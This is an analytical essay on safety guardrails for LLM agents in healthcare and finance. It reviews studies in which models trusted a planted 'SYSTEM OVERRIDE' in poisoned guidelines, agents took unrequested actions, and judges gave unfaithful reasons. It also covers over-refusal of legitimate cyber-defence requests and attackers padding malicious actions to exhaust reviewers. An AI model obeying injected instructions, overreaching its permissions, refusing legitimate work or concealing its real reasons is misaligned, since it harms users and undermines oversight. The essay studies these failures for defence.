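In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise an altered guideline. They wrote 500 emergency and hospital cases and paired each with two guideline excerpts, one authentic and one with a single harmful or suspicious change. They showed the pairs to 21 models in random order and asked which excerpt was more trustworthy. The models chose the altered version in 40.6% of 10,500 comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

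The order of the guideline excerpts affected the models' choices far more than the content did. The models chose the first excerpt 72.7% of the time. They were right in 82.3% of cases when the authentic version came first, but in only 36.7% when the altered version did. A model that chose the first excerpt at that rate without reading either one would have been right in 72.7% and 27.3% of cases, so reading them added less than 10 percentage points in either order.

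The alterations that could hurt patients were the hardest to detect. Models chose the altered version 61.7% of the time when it lacked a drug warning, and about 55% of the time when it omitted an allergy, violated a contraindication or gave a wrong dose. They chose a version marked as outdated only 11.9% of the time. These percentages are approximate because the paper's counts for each alteration add up to more than 10,500.

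In two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model described the excerpts as equivalent. Some models treated a planted "SYSTEM OVERRIDE" instruction as a sign of a standardised protocol. Models designed to reason at length chose correctly 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.4% for the others. But the best of them, DeepSeek Reasoner, chose wrongly more than half the time when the alteration removed a warning or changed a dose.

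The test was artificial in ways that could matter. The models had no tools for checking a source, and they had to choose one excerpt, with no option to reject both. A hospital's search system would seldom return two nearly identical guidelines side by side. But it might well return only the altered one, leaving the model nothing to compare it with.

Omar and colleagues didn't test any defences. A rule would probably work better here than a model's judgment, since code can check that a guideline file exactly matches the copy the hospital approved. That would catch later tampering, and an expiry date would catch old versions. But if the approved copy was wrong from the start, both checks would pass it, and someone with medical knowledge would have to find the mistake.

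### What researchers have measured

Most safety research on medical language models has measured something simpler than this. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi et al., 2026) reviewed 247 studies that reported numerical evaluations of these models. It sorted their measurements into categories based on Japan's official guidelines on AI for business.

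| Type of evidence | Studies, out of 247 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 143 |
| Fairness and inclusiveness | 93 |
| Data quality | 47 |
| Prevention of misinformation | 44 |
| Control of harmful information | 23 |
| Management of high-risk uses | 20 |
| Robustness | 17 |
| Explainability | 15 |
| Verifiability | 11 |
| Privacy protection | 2 |
| Security | 0 |

The absence of security studies is striking because agents are starting to open patient records. It reflects what researchers chose to measure and doesn't show that the models were insecure. The search ended in January 2025, so it missed later work on clinical guardrails.

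The categories are rough. Matsuoka and colleagues sorted measurements into them by keyword, with help from a language model, and counted terms such as "concise" and "comprehensive" under fairness and inclusiveness. A study that measured only whether answers were concise could therefore have counted as evidence on fairness. The researchers checked that their sorting was consistent, but didn't have other people check whether it was right.

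Accuracy, the most common measure, is at least relevant to domain errors, and it averaged 0.73 across the studies on a scale from 0 to 1. But a model's accuracy on prepared questions is a poor guide to a guardrail's value, because the guardrail can help only when the model is wrong. To measure that value, researchers would have to record which of the model's errors the guardrail stopped and which correct answers it blocked.

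None of these studies measured whether guardrails improve outcomes for patients or clients, such as by reducing drug injuries or investment losses. Brodeur and colleagues came closest by following real patients' records for eight weeks, but they used the records to establish the diagnosis and had no comparison group. In finance, Gehrmann and colleagues tested guardrails on text from staged attacks, so there were no client losses to measure.

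## False alarms, over-caution and the human reviewer

A guardrail that catches wrong doses can still be impractical for a clinic if it also stops too many correct ones. Even a low false alarm rate can cause this problem, because harmless cases usually far outnumber dangerous ones and somebody has to deal with every alarm.

### How many alarms are real

Let d be the share of cases that are dangerous, m the guardrail's miss rate and f its false alarm rate. Out of all cases, the guardrail correctly stops (1 − m)d and wrongly stops f(1 − d). Therefore

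share of alarms that are real = (1 − m)d / [ (1 − m)d + f(1 − d) ]

Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, make this calculation for monitors that watch coding agents. They call a run "rogue" if the agent departs from its task in a way that causes or risks harm, for instance by sending passwords to an outside server. They tested four monitors on 108 rogue runs and 108 clean runs of the same tasks. The best was an LLM judge, which caught 95.4% of the rogue runs and raised false alarms on 5.6% of the clean ones. In their larger test collection, 8.1% of runs are rogue, which gives

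0.954 × 0.081 / (0.954 × 0.081 + 0.056 × 0.919) = 0.60

At that rate, three in five alarms would be real. But the researchers chose the 8.1% share of rogue runs when they put the collection together, and few companies would keep an agent that went rogue so often. Suppose one run in a thousand is rogue. In 100,000 runs, the judge would flag about 95 of the 100 rogue ones and 5,594 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 1.7% of its alarms would be real, so a reviewer would see about 59 false alarms for each real one. For even half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, roughly the share of runs that are rogue.

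The last two columns below apply the formula to all four monitors.

| Monitor | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Real alarms if 8.1% of runs are rogue | Real alarms if 0.1% are rogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 4.6% | 5.6% | 60% | 1.7% |
| Patterns first, judge for unclear cases | 24.1% | 44.4% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 847 text patterns | 13.9% | 77.8% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 23 kinds of constraint | 75.9% | 25.0% | 8% | 0.1% |

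The text patterns catch 86% of rogue runs, but they are barely better than chance in the last two columns, where a monitor that raised alarms at random would score 8.1% and 0.1%. On average, their alarms came five steps before the agent did anything wrong. A reviewer who checked at that point would find nothing and would probably let the agent continue.

Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern-based monitors are unsuited to live oversight. That is fair for patterns that match suspicious-looking code, which is common in ordinary programming, but it doesn't extend to the shop's refund rule, which compares an amount and a customer with the shop's own records. The combined monitor did worse than the judge alone on both error rates, because it used the patterns to decide the cases they marked as clear, without passing those cases to the judge. Anyone who adds rules to a judge could run into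 the same problem.

The judge's false-alarm rate of 5.6% is based on about 6 false alarms in 108 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%. With 8.1% of runs rogue, between about 42% and 76% of alarms would then be real. Language models generated all the runs. Everyday work might set off fewer alarms than the clean runs, which were versions of tasks that the researchers had designed around security incidents.

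### When any layer can block

False alarms accumulate in a stack where any layer can stop a case. If n layers raise false alarms independently, each at rate f, the stack's false alarm rate is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If five layers each stopped 2% of harmless cases independently, together they would stop 1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6%. Correlation between layers lowers this combined false-alarm rate, whereas it raises the combined miss rate. If all five layers stopped the same harmless cases, the stack would stop only 2%. But layers can also interact, as in the seven-layer stack on Vicuna-7B that refused 83% of harmless prompts.

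A check that runs before every step of a task has a similar problem. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps, a harmless 20-step task has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm.

A designer can reduce false alarms by requiring at least two layers to agree before the stack blocks anything. With five independent layers that each have a 2% false alarm rate, this would cut the stack's false alarm rate from 9.6% to 0.4%. But if each layer misses 10% of dangerous cases, the rule would also raise the stack's miss rate from 0.001% to 0.046%. Real layers make overlapping errors, so both rates would be higher in practice.

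### What over-caution costs

Whether fewer misses justify more false alarms depends on what each kind of error costs:

expected cost per case = (cost of a miss) × m × d + (cost of a false alarm) × f × (1 − d)

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies this to LLMs that check other systems' work. Giving them a detailed record of how the work was done lowered their miss rate from 1.4% to 0% but raised their false alarm rate from 39% to 60%. If half of all items are flawed, the detailed record is worth using only when a miss is at least fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. If one item in a thousand is flawed and the error rates stay the same, a miss would have to be about 15,000 times as harmful. A fatal overdose may well be that much worse than an unnecessary call to a nurse, but most prescribing errors are not.

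Over-caution can also deny help to professionals whose legitimate work resembles an attack. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, with rates ranging from 6.6% to 19.5% across models. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", but only 11.2% of equivalent requests without those words. The refusals came from the models themselves, but a learned guardrail that reacts to vocabulary would make the same mistake.

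Refusal rates can be much lower in other fields. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the language model Beam responded properly to 97.2% of 144 harmless biology questions, while the other models compared did so for between 97.7% and 100%. The benchmark's developers wrote those questions for general users, whereas network defenders often have to ask exactly what an attacker would ask.

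### Cautious advice in a Chinese hospital

An over-cautious system can also push people toward one kind of decision while answering every question. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a preregistered field experiment at a public hospital in Sichuan, China, in June and July 2025. When an adult patient booked an appointment online, the booking system decided at random whether to offer her a medical chatbot to use beforehand. The main comparison covers 11,666 visits to 117 physicians, who saw patients with and without the offer. The patients averaged about 45 years old, and 44% were farmers. They used the chatbot before 17% of the visits for which it was offered.

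The chatbot was far more cautious about drugs than about tests. It attached a warning to 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of liability. A developer may be blamed for recommending a harmful drug, while patients and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. Six widely used models showed the same imbalance when the researchers gave them the patients' opening messages, although their caution about drugs varied greatly.

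Physicians' decisions moved in the direction of the advice. The offer of the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from a baseline of about 87%, and raised the share with a diagnostic test by 2.7 points, from about 23%. Dividing by the 17% who used the chatbot gives the estimated effect on users:

4.6 / 0.17 ≈ 27 points fewer prescriptions, and 2.7 / 0.17 ≈ 16 points more tests

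This calculation assumes that the offer made no difference to patients who ignored it. The changes occurred mostly among physicians who said they welcomed patients' input. Total spending did not change significantly.

Chen and colleagues leave open whether patients were better or worse off overall. They found no sign of worse short-term outcomes, and over-prescription is common in China, so some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary. The experiment had no group with a less cautious chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of the caution from that of getting any advice before an appointment. The caution came from the model's training, not from a separate guardrail. Still, physicians changed their treatment after patients read advice that no content filter would flag, so a clinic shouldn't assume that extra warnings are harmless.

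### The reviewer as a layer

Escalation is the usual remedy when blocking would be too costly. But a human reviewer also has a miss rate. If the reviewer approves a share h of the dangerous cases that the guardrail escalates, and the guardrail lets other cases through, then

joint miss rate = m + (1 − m)h

A study that counts every escalation as a catch, which reversed several of Yang's comparisons between guardrails, sets h to zero.

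Two well-known problems raise h. The first is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The second is alert fatigue, in which people receive so many alarms that they stop examining them. Alert fatigue has long been a problem in the centres where analysts monitor computer networks for attacks, and *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 publications on using AI to reduce it.

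*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026) measured how well ordinary users supervise an agent. In August, 113 US residents from outside the software industry each oversaw a simulated day in which an agent proposed 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

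| How the system handled permission | Participants | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Participant approved or denied every action | 34 | 40% |
| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 44 | 46% |
| Participant set standing rules in advance | 35 | 60% |

The standing rules did worst because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

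Fatigue probably doesn't explain these results, since nobody faced more than 18 decisions. Some participants may have welcomed the extra help. In the group that decided on every action, 30 of 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would consider harmful. Without that action, the group's approval rate falls from 40% to 32%. The actions also involved no real money or messages. Participants in all three groups still reported a high degree of control, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much they had stopped.

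Expertise reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of the least experienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and that of the most experienced from 82.3% to 45.5%. Training may not remove the bias either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received correct advice.

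More favourable evidence comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, in which cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of responses from Google's AMIE. Cardiologists who worked with the system usually spotted these and made fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% is based on cardiologists' own reports, so it may leave out hallucinations they missed.

Attention alone may not be enough, because a reviewer also has to know what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected its output, but not in the way that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than others.

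### More escalation, less safety

Escalating more cases can make a system less safe if it exhausts the reviewer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, which some do to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a tiring reviewer with a simple formula. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at review number ℓ is

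r(ℓ) = max( 0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C) )

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, catches half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and catches only one in five from the 65th onward.

Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, most of them dangerous or hard to judge. With C = 25, escalating every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones. Escalating only 64% of the actions reduced that to 42%, because the reviewer was less tired when the dangerous ones arrived. An attacker could exploit the reviewer's fatigue by surrounding a malicious action with harmless ones. In the simulation, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success against a guardrail that escalated most routine actions.

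No people took part in the simulation, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. A clinic therefore can't use the percentages to decide how much to escalate. It would have to measure how its own nurses' error rates change during a shift.

### Passing on only the doubtful cases

Selective deferral is meant to reduce the reviewer's workload by having the agent estimate its own uncertainty and pass on only the doubtful cases. It works well only if the agent is less certain when it is wrong, and overall accuracy is a poor guide to that. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. One needed human review of 39.2% of cases to reach the same reliability that the other reached with 29.6%.

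*On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (Zhang, Wölflein et al., 2026) tested selective deferral with an agent that can run entirely on a hospital's own computers. The agent questions a simulated patient, orders tests and names a diagnosis. The researchers estimated its uncertainty by running each consultation five times from the start and having another model score how similar the five diagnoses were in meaning. The agent handled the case alone if the score was at least 0.90 and otherwise deferred to a clinician.

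The main test used 551 cases from a Boston hospital's records, each with one of seven conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia.

| Agent's diagnosis | Deferred | Handled by the agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 49 | 3 | 52 |
| Right | 230 | 269 | 499 |
| Total | 279 | 272 | 551 |

The agent deferred 50.6% of the cases and was right in 98.9% of those it kept, compared with 90.6% of all cases. The deferral rule missed 3 of the 52 wrong diagnoses (a 6% miss rate) and deferred 230 of the 499 correct ones (a 46% false alarm rate). The agent made only three errors in the 272 cases it kept, so its true error rate on such cases could be anywhere from 0.4% to 3%.

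Agreement between runs was a better signal of accuracy than the probability the model assigned to its own words. When Zhang and colleagues withheld the medical history from the simulated patient, the patient made up symptoms and the agent's accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. Agreement also fell sharply, but the probability score changed much less, and for pneumonia it rose. However, repeated runs require about five times as much computation.

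### Errors made with confidence

An agent that makes the same mistake in all five runs looks certain, so it never defers. The runs can all fail together, as correlated layers can, because they share a model and a patient record.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that deferral reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. Using ten runs instead of five cut the number of errors from three to one among the cases the agent kept, and slightly lowered the share it kept. They also argue that some of the apparent errors were not errors. In one case, the agent's diagnosis agreed with the radiology report, but the hospital's coding system had no code for that condition, so the official label was different.

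On a harder set of published case reports, even the best threshold let the agent keep 32% of cases at 89.9% accuracy, so about one in ten of its confident diagnoses was wrong. Physicians reviewed ten of these errors. Some were reasonable diagnoses given what was known when the patient arrived, but others were real mistakes, such as diagnosing blood cancer in a patient with an overactive parathyroid gland. A clinic can't tell at the time which confident diagnoses are wrong, but it could estimate how many are by having physicians review a random sample.

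The cases the agent defers can't be assumed safe either, because the study didn't test whether clinicians would catch the agent's errors. The agent was right in 82% of the deferred cases, so a physician who sees its diagnosis first may get used to agreeing. Yan's first group approved 40% of unrequested actions. If physicians accepted the same share of the 49 wrong diagnoses in the deferred cases, about 20 errors would get through, compared with 3 in the cases the agent kept. Having physicians record their own diagnosis before seeing the agent's could reduce that risk.

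## Do guardrails make an agent's decisions explainable?

When an agent refuses a loan or ranks a patient as non-urgent, "explain the decision" can mean three things. The person affected wants to know why the agent made that decision. If a guardrail blocked an answer along the way, the operator wants to know why. An auditor wants a record of what happened that she can check months later. Guardrails help much more with explaining blocked answers and keeping records than with explaining the decision itself.

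### One refused loan

Suppose a woman asks her bank's agent for a $15,000 loan. The agent reads a year of her bank statements and recommends refusal. Its draft letter says her income fell when she went on maternity leave. The bank's guardrail blocks any letter that mentions pregnancy or maternity, so the agent has to write another. The second draft says her income is too irregular to support the repayments. This draft passes the guardrail, and the bank sends it.

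The bank knows why the guardrail blocked the first draft. If its log holds both drafts, the statements and the version of the rule in force, an auditor can reconstruct the case. But nobody knows why the agent recommended refusal. The maternity leave may have been the reason both times. If so, the guardrail changed only the wording, and the applicant knows less than she would have without it, because her letter no longer mentions the leave.

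Liu and colleagues list a lack of explainability among the drawbacks of guardrails. They attribute explainability to designs in which an agent reviews its own plan or debates it with other agents.

### The rule that fired

A rule-based guardrail gives the most exact reason for a block because it reports the condition that caused the block. The reason can still mislead if several conditions failed and the guardrail reports only one.

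Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives an example based on the rules for US public housing. A family has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a home it could live in, and either fact bars it from admission. A language model asked to explain the refusal mentioned only the assets. If the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, the home will still disqualify it.

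Let C be the facts that an explanation cites and the applicant could change without asking for something else. Let R₁, R₂ and so on be the smallest sets of facts that are each enough for a refusal. Then

some change to the facts in C reverses the refusal ⇔ C shares at least one fact with every Rᵢ

For the family, R₁ contains only the assets and R₂ only the home, so a useful explanation has to cite both.

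Arunkumar tested 20 language models on refusals from seven rule systems, including food assistance and student aid. When a refusal had several reasons, explanations from five leading commercial models met this condition in 92% to 99% of cases, compared with 23% to 70% for the smallest open models. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models averaged 84%. Asking for every rule that caused the refusal raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points for all 14 open models that had room to improve.

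These figures are optimistic, because an explanation can meet the condition without identifying which change would work. When Arunkumar asked three of the smaller models what the applicant should change and then applied their advice, only 17% to 21% of the explanations led to approval.

An LLM judge can miss a useless explanation if the operator asks only whether it is correct. Three judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations at least 4 out of 5 for correctness, and these ratings barely separated the useful ones from the useless ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would work, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna ranked a useful explanation above a useless one about 97% of the time.

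Arunkumar recommends building explanations from the code that makes the decision. For a rule-based guardrail, this means evaluating every condition and listing all the failures. The shop's refund rule would need this change because it returns only one failed condition, but a full list would also reveal more about the policy to an attacker.

### Scores and categories

A classifier usually offers less explanation. Anthropic's probe produces a weighted sum of activations, and a user can't dispute a number like that. Some learned guardrails give more detail. *OmniGuard* (2025) describes one that returns a verdict, the categories that the material violates and a written critique. A user can at least contest a category such as "medical advice", though it doesn't identify the words that triggered it.

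If a developer asks GOV.UK Chat's LLM judge to explain a block, the judge generates new text after the verdict, which may not describe how it reached that verdict.

### Arguing from the policy

An LLM judge can write out its reasons and cite the policy. The most elaborate version is *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, February 2026). To judge an answer, the system retrieves the three policy passages closest to it in meaning. A language model playing the attacker argues from those passages that the answer is dangerous, and another playing the defender argues that it is acceptable. After two rounds, a judge model gives the answer two scores from 1 to 3, one for how far it breaks the policy and one for how much practical harm it could do. Code adds the scores. A total of 2 or 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.

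Averaged over eight test sets, the best version was right 87% of the time, compared with 86% for WildGuard, a trained classifier. The debate therefore added little accuracy. Its main advantages are the written argument and the ability to change the policy without retraining. When Suleymanov and colleagues replaced the safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism, the system classified 90% of 100 edits correctly, compared with 86% for the same model without the debate.

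They also applied it to 33 difficult cases under European privacy and copyright law. A legal expert who reviewed the reasoning and verdicts agreed in 31 of them (93.9%). The expert read the system's argument before deciding whether to agree, which may have raised the agreement rate.

Some of the system's apparent errors may be mistakes in the test sets. In one case, a user asked how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs, and a model gave instructions. The test set labels this answer safe, but Suleymanov and colleagues call it unsafe, citing a policy against presenting false information as fact. In another case, also labeled safe, a model agreed to help with a fake news article meant to cause panic. Both corrections look right, but examples picked by the researchers don't show how often the system is right when it disagrees with a label.

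The diabetes case also shows a problem with written reasons. The justification cites a second policy, against prompts that bypass safeguards, which doesn't obviously apply to a question about cinnamon. The first reason is good, but a reader can't tell from the text which of the two, if either, led to the verdict.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

An explanation is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the verdict, whether or not those reasons are sound. The legal expert's agreement is evidence that the reasons were sound, but it is little evidence that they produced the verdict.

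Researchers test faithfulness by changing one input and checking whether the verdict and the stated reasons change. The bank could remove every sign of maternity leave from the statements, keep the amounts and dates of the income the same, and run the agent again. If the agent then recommended approval, "irregular income" could not have been the whole reason for the refusal.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) did this with six LLM judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Each judge chose the better of two texts and gave a short reason. The researchers put made-up dates on the texts, 1950 on one and 2025 on the other, and then swapped the dates. The table gives the results for 100 pairs of creative texts. The middle column shows the difference between how often the judge chose the first text when it was dated 2025 and when it was dated 1950.

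| Judge | Shift in verdicts when the labels were swapped | Reasons that mentioned the date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 points | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 points | 1% |

Anyone who audited these judges by reading their reasons would have concluded that the date had almost no effect. On factual questions, Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen in 57%, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. A recent date may be a fair reason to prefer a factual answer, though. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study that used the same test, found that the reasons never mentioned the labels. The six judges are old by now, and newer ones may mention such influences more often.

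Requiring a model to record its evidence before it gives a verdict can make its stated reasons more faithful. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare summaries under false labels about what kind of program had written them. When they revealed the true labels, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts, although the summaries were the same. Telling the models to work through a list of criteria first hardly reduced this rate. It fell to between 5% and 22% when each model had to write notes with quotations, could not edit them afterwards, and had to score the summaries from the notes alone. A guardrail could use the same procedure, but Tapwal and colleagues tested it only on summaries and report no confidence intervals.

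Some guardrails seem to reach a verdict before they write any reasons. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained the same small model twice on the same examples, once to write its reasoning before the verdict and once to give only the verdict. The two versions scored 81.35 and 81.42 out of 100 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. When Na had a guardrail write its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed in only about 5% of cases. That alone proves little, since sound reasoning about a clear case should reach the same verdict every time. But a probe of the model's activations could also detect the verdict almost as confidently near the start of the reasoning as at the end.

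A guardrail's final decision can also fail to follow from its written reasoning, as *ConsisGuard* (2026) describes. And an improvement in an agent's safety doesn't show that the guardrail's reasons were good. In one experiment in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, irrelevant text in place of the guardrail's normal feedback raised the agent's safety score by 3.46 points, while task completion fell by 10.49 points.

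Written reasoning may be more useful in medicine, where the judgments are harder. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, found that step-by-step reasoning tends to bring their ratings closer to clinicians'. But the judges are better at detecting errors than omissions. In one study in the review, five judges matched clinicians 97.6% of the time on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but only 68.2% of the time on whether it left something out. A reviewer who relies on a judge's reasons may therefore miss an omitted warning.

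### Asking the agent itself

Since no guardrail explains why the agent recommended refusing the loan, the bank might read the agent's reasoning. Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and it often contains more information than the answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers gave models hints about the answer to a question. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time, but never in its answers. These figures are approximate because they are based on keywords, but they suggest that a log should keep the reasoning as well as the answer.

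Even the full reasoning may not match what the model does next. *BEAVER* (2025) examined two reasoning models on tasks that required secure code. The code drafted in the reasoning was often safe, but in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, the final answer carried a proven risk of being insecure. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have approved these answers. The final answer matched the reasoning more reliably when the model decided to refuse. When the reasoning on a prompt about toxic content ended in a refusal, a risky answer followed at most 5.8% of the time.

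### Proof that a guardrail ran

An outsider checking a record first has to know that it is genuine. A company can switch off a guardrail to save money and still claim that it checked every answer. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a way for users to verify this claim without seeing the company's agent.

Their method uses an enclave, a protected area of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. It also uses hashes, which are short fingerprints of data that change if anything in the data changes. The method has four steps:

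1. The developer loads a program containing the guardrail, whose code is public, into the enclave. The enclave computes a hash of the program, m.
2. The developer loads the private agent, and the program passes everything that enters or leaves the agent through the guardrail.
3. For each answer, the enclave signs a document containing m and a second hash, d = Hash(question, answer).
4. The user checks the signature, compares m with the hash of the public code, and compares d with the hash of her own question and answer.

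Jin and colleagues tried altering the guardrail's code, the signed document and the answer, and the check detected all 210 attempts. Running inside the enclave made the guardrails and the agent 25% to 38% slower, and signing took another tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much as an ordinary one, but at 19 cents an hour, the expense would be negligible for a hospital.

A valid proof shows only that the guardrail ran, so its verdict can still be wrong. In the same tests, Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of unsafe cases, and each of those could have come with a valid proof. Publishing the guardrail's code also lets a dishonest developer test ways to get past it. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that jailbreaks its own guardrail and then shows users the proof. Users also have to trust the company that runs the enclave, which in these tests was Amazon.

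Each proof covers a single answer, so a set of valid proofs doesn't show that the log is complete. Numbering the requests in sequence would help an auditor notice gaps. The log should also include rejected drafts, since the bank's first letter is the best clue to what influenced the agent. It should record the documents the agent read, the versions of the model and the policy, and any decision by a human reviewer.

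With such a log, an auditor can rerun a rule and get the same verdict, though an LLM judge may give a different verdict when rerun. The auditor can also test whether the agent's explanation was faithful by rerunning the loan application without the maternity leave, but only if the bank can still run the version of the model that made the recommendation.

### Where a reason and a log are enough

Defenders of guardrails can reply that we don't ask for more from people. A loan officer may not know what swayed her, and a customer who appeals only disputes whether her stated reason is true and sufficient. Arunkumar notes that data-protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. Suleymanov and colleagues expect that complying with regulations will require systems that can cite the specific rule behind a decision. On this view, a complete log and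 a reason the applicant can contest are enough to meet legal and practical needs.

The claim that guardrails make an agent's decisions explainable is convincing when a rule makes the decision. If code rejects a family's application because their assets exceed the limit, the family can dispute the figure and an official can repeat the check. Guardrails also explain many blocked answers well enough. For example, a patient whose question goes straight to a nurse loses little by not knowing the classifier's score.

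It is much less convincing when the model makes the decision. The bank's second letter gives a true and relevant reason, and its log may be complete, yet the agent could be refusing women because they took maternity leave. A single applicant can't discover this, and an appeal about her irregular income wouldn't expose it. Human loan officers can hide their motives too, but one agent may handle every application the bank receives, so a hidden bias could affect all of them.

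The bank can avoid much of the problem by letting the agent extract income and debts from the statements and having code apply a published formula. The letter would then give the actual reason for the refusal, and an auditor would mainly need to check the extracted figures and the formula. Triage is harder to divide this way, because no formula covers everything a patient might say about how she feels.

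## How to assess a guarded agent before relying on it

Hospitals and banks usually can't see how an agent's model reaches its decisions, but they can measure how often the guarded agent does something dangerous. For this to be useful, they have to test the system they will run, under the conditions it will face, and know how much they can conclude if the agent does nothing dangerous during the test. This section uses the clinic's prescription agent as an example.

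### The use and the outcomes to prevent

The clinic should start by writing down what the agent is for and what must not happen. The description of its job should be specific enough to test, such as "renews blood-pressure prescriptions for adults who are not pregnant". "Helps patients with their medication" can't be tested because it has no limits.

The outcomes should be events, such as a patient receiving twice her dose or going a week without tablets. A reply, a tool call or a refusal can each cause such an event, so testers who look for events will find failures that a search for unsafe text would miss. Clinicians, pharmacists and reception staff should all add to the list, because nobody will measure the miss rate for an outcome that isn't on it. The clinic should also decide before testing how often it could accept each outcome, because once it has the results it may be tempted to accept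 whatever rate the agent achieved.

Results from other hospitals can't replace the clinic's own tests. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) cites a commercial algorithm that many hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis, yet raised alerts for 18% of all admissions. The algorithm was not an LLM agent, but its buyers were in the same position, because they relied on a system that performed much worse in practice than they needed.

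### Testing the stack as it will run

Testers should assess the whole agent, with the same model, instructions, tools, guardrails and connecting software that the clinic will use. Scores for separate layers can't replace this test, because the layers overlap and interact. The connecting software can also fail, as it once did in Anthropic's tests.

The tests have to cover tool calls as well as text. On Uber's own benchmark, *Persona Guardrail* approved 4.7% of the cases it should have stopped, compared with 25.0% for a generic LLM guardrail. But it checks only the user's request and the agent's final reply, so these figures don't cover the agent's actions in between.

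The surest way to test actions is to compare the agent's records before and after each task. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) do this for 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. When a conversation ends, code checks whether the database is in the required state and fails the run for any wrong, missing or extra change. This check allows for different correct ways of doing a task, and it catches an agent that tells a customer her refund is on its way when it has refunded someone else. But an agent can reach the right final state by a risky route, so testers should also record constraint violations along the way, as Qi and colleagues advise.

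Some of the testers should be adaptive attackers, since defences that stop nearly every known attack have often failed against people who studied them. The test report should state how many attackers there were, how long they worked, what they knew about the guardrails and what they could earn by succeeding. A clinic can use a finding such as "Four testers who had read the rules spent 300 hours and got no controlled drug approved", but not one such as "Resistant to attack". The attackers should have at least the resources a real attacker would use, which may be far greater for a bank's payment agent than for a prescription renewal service that handles no controlled drugs.

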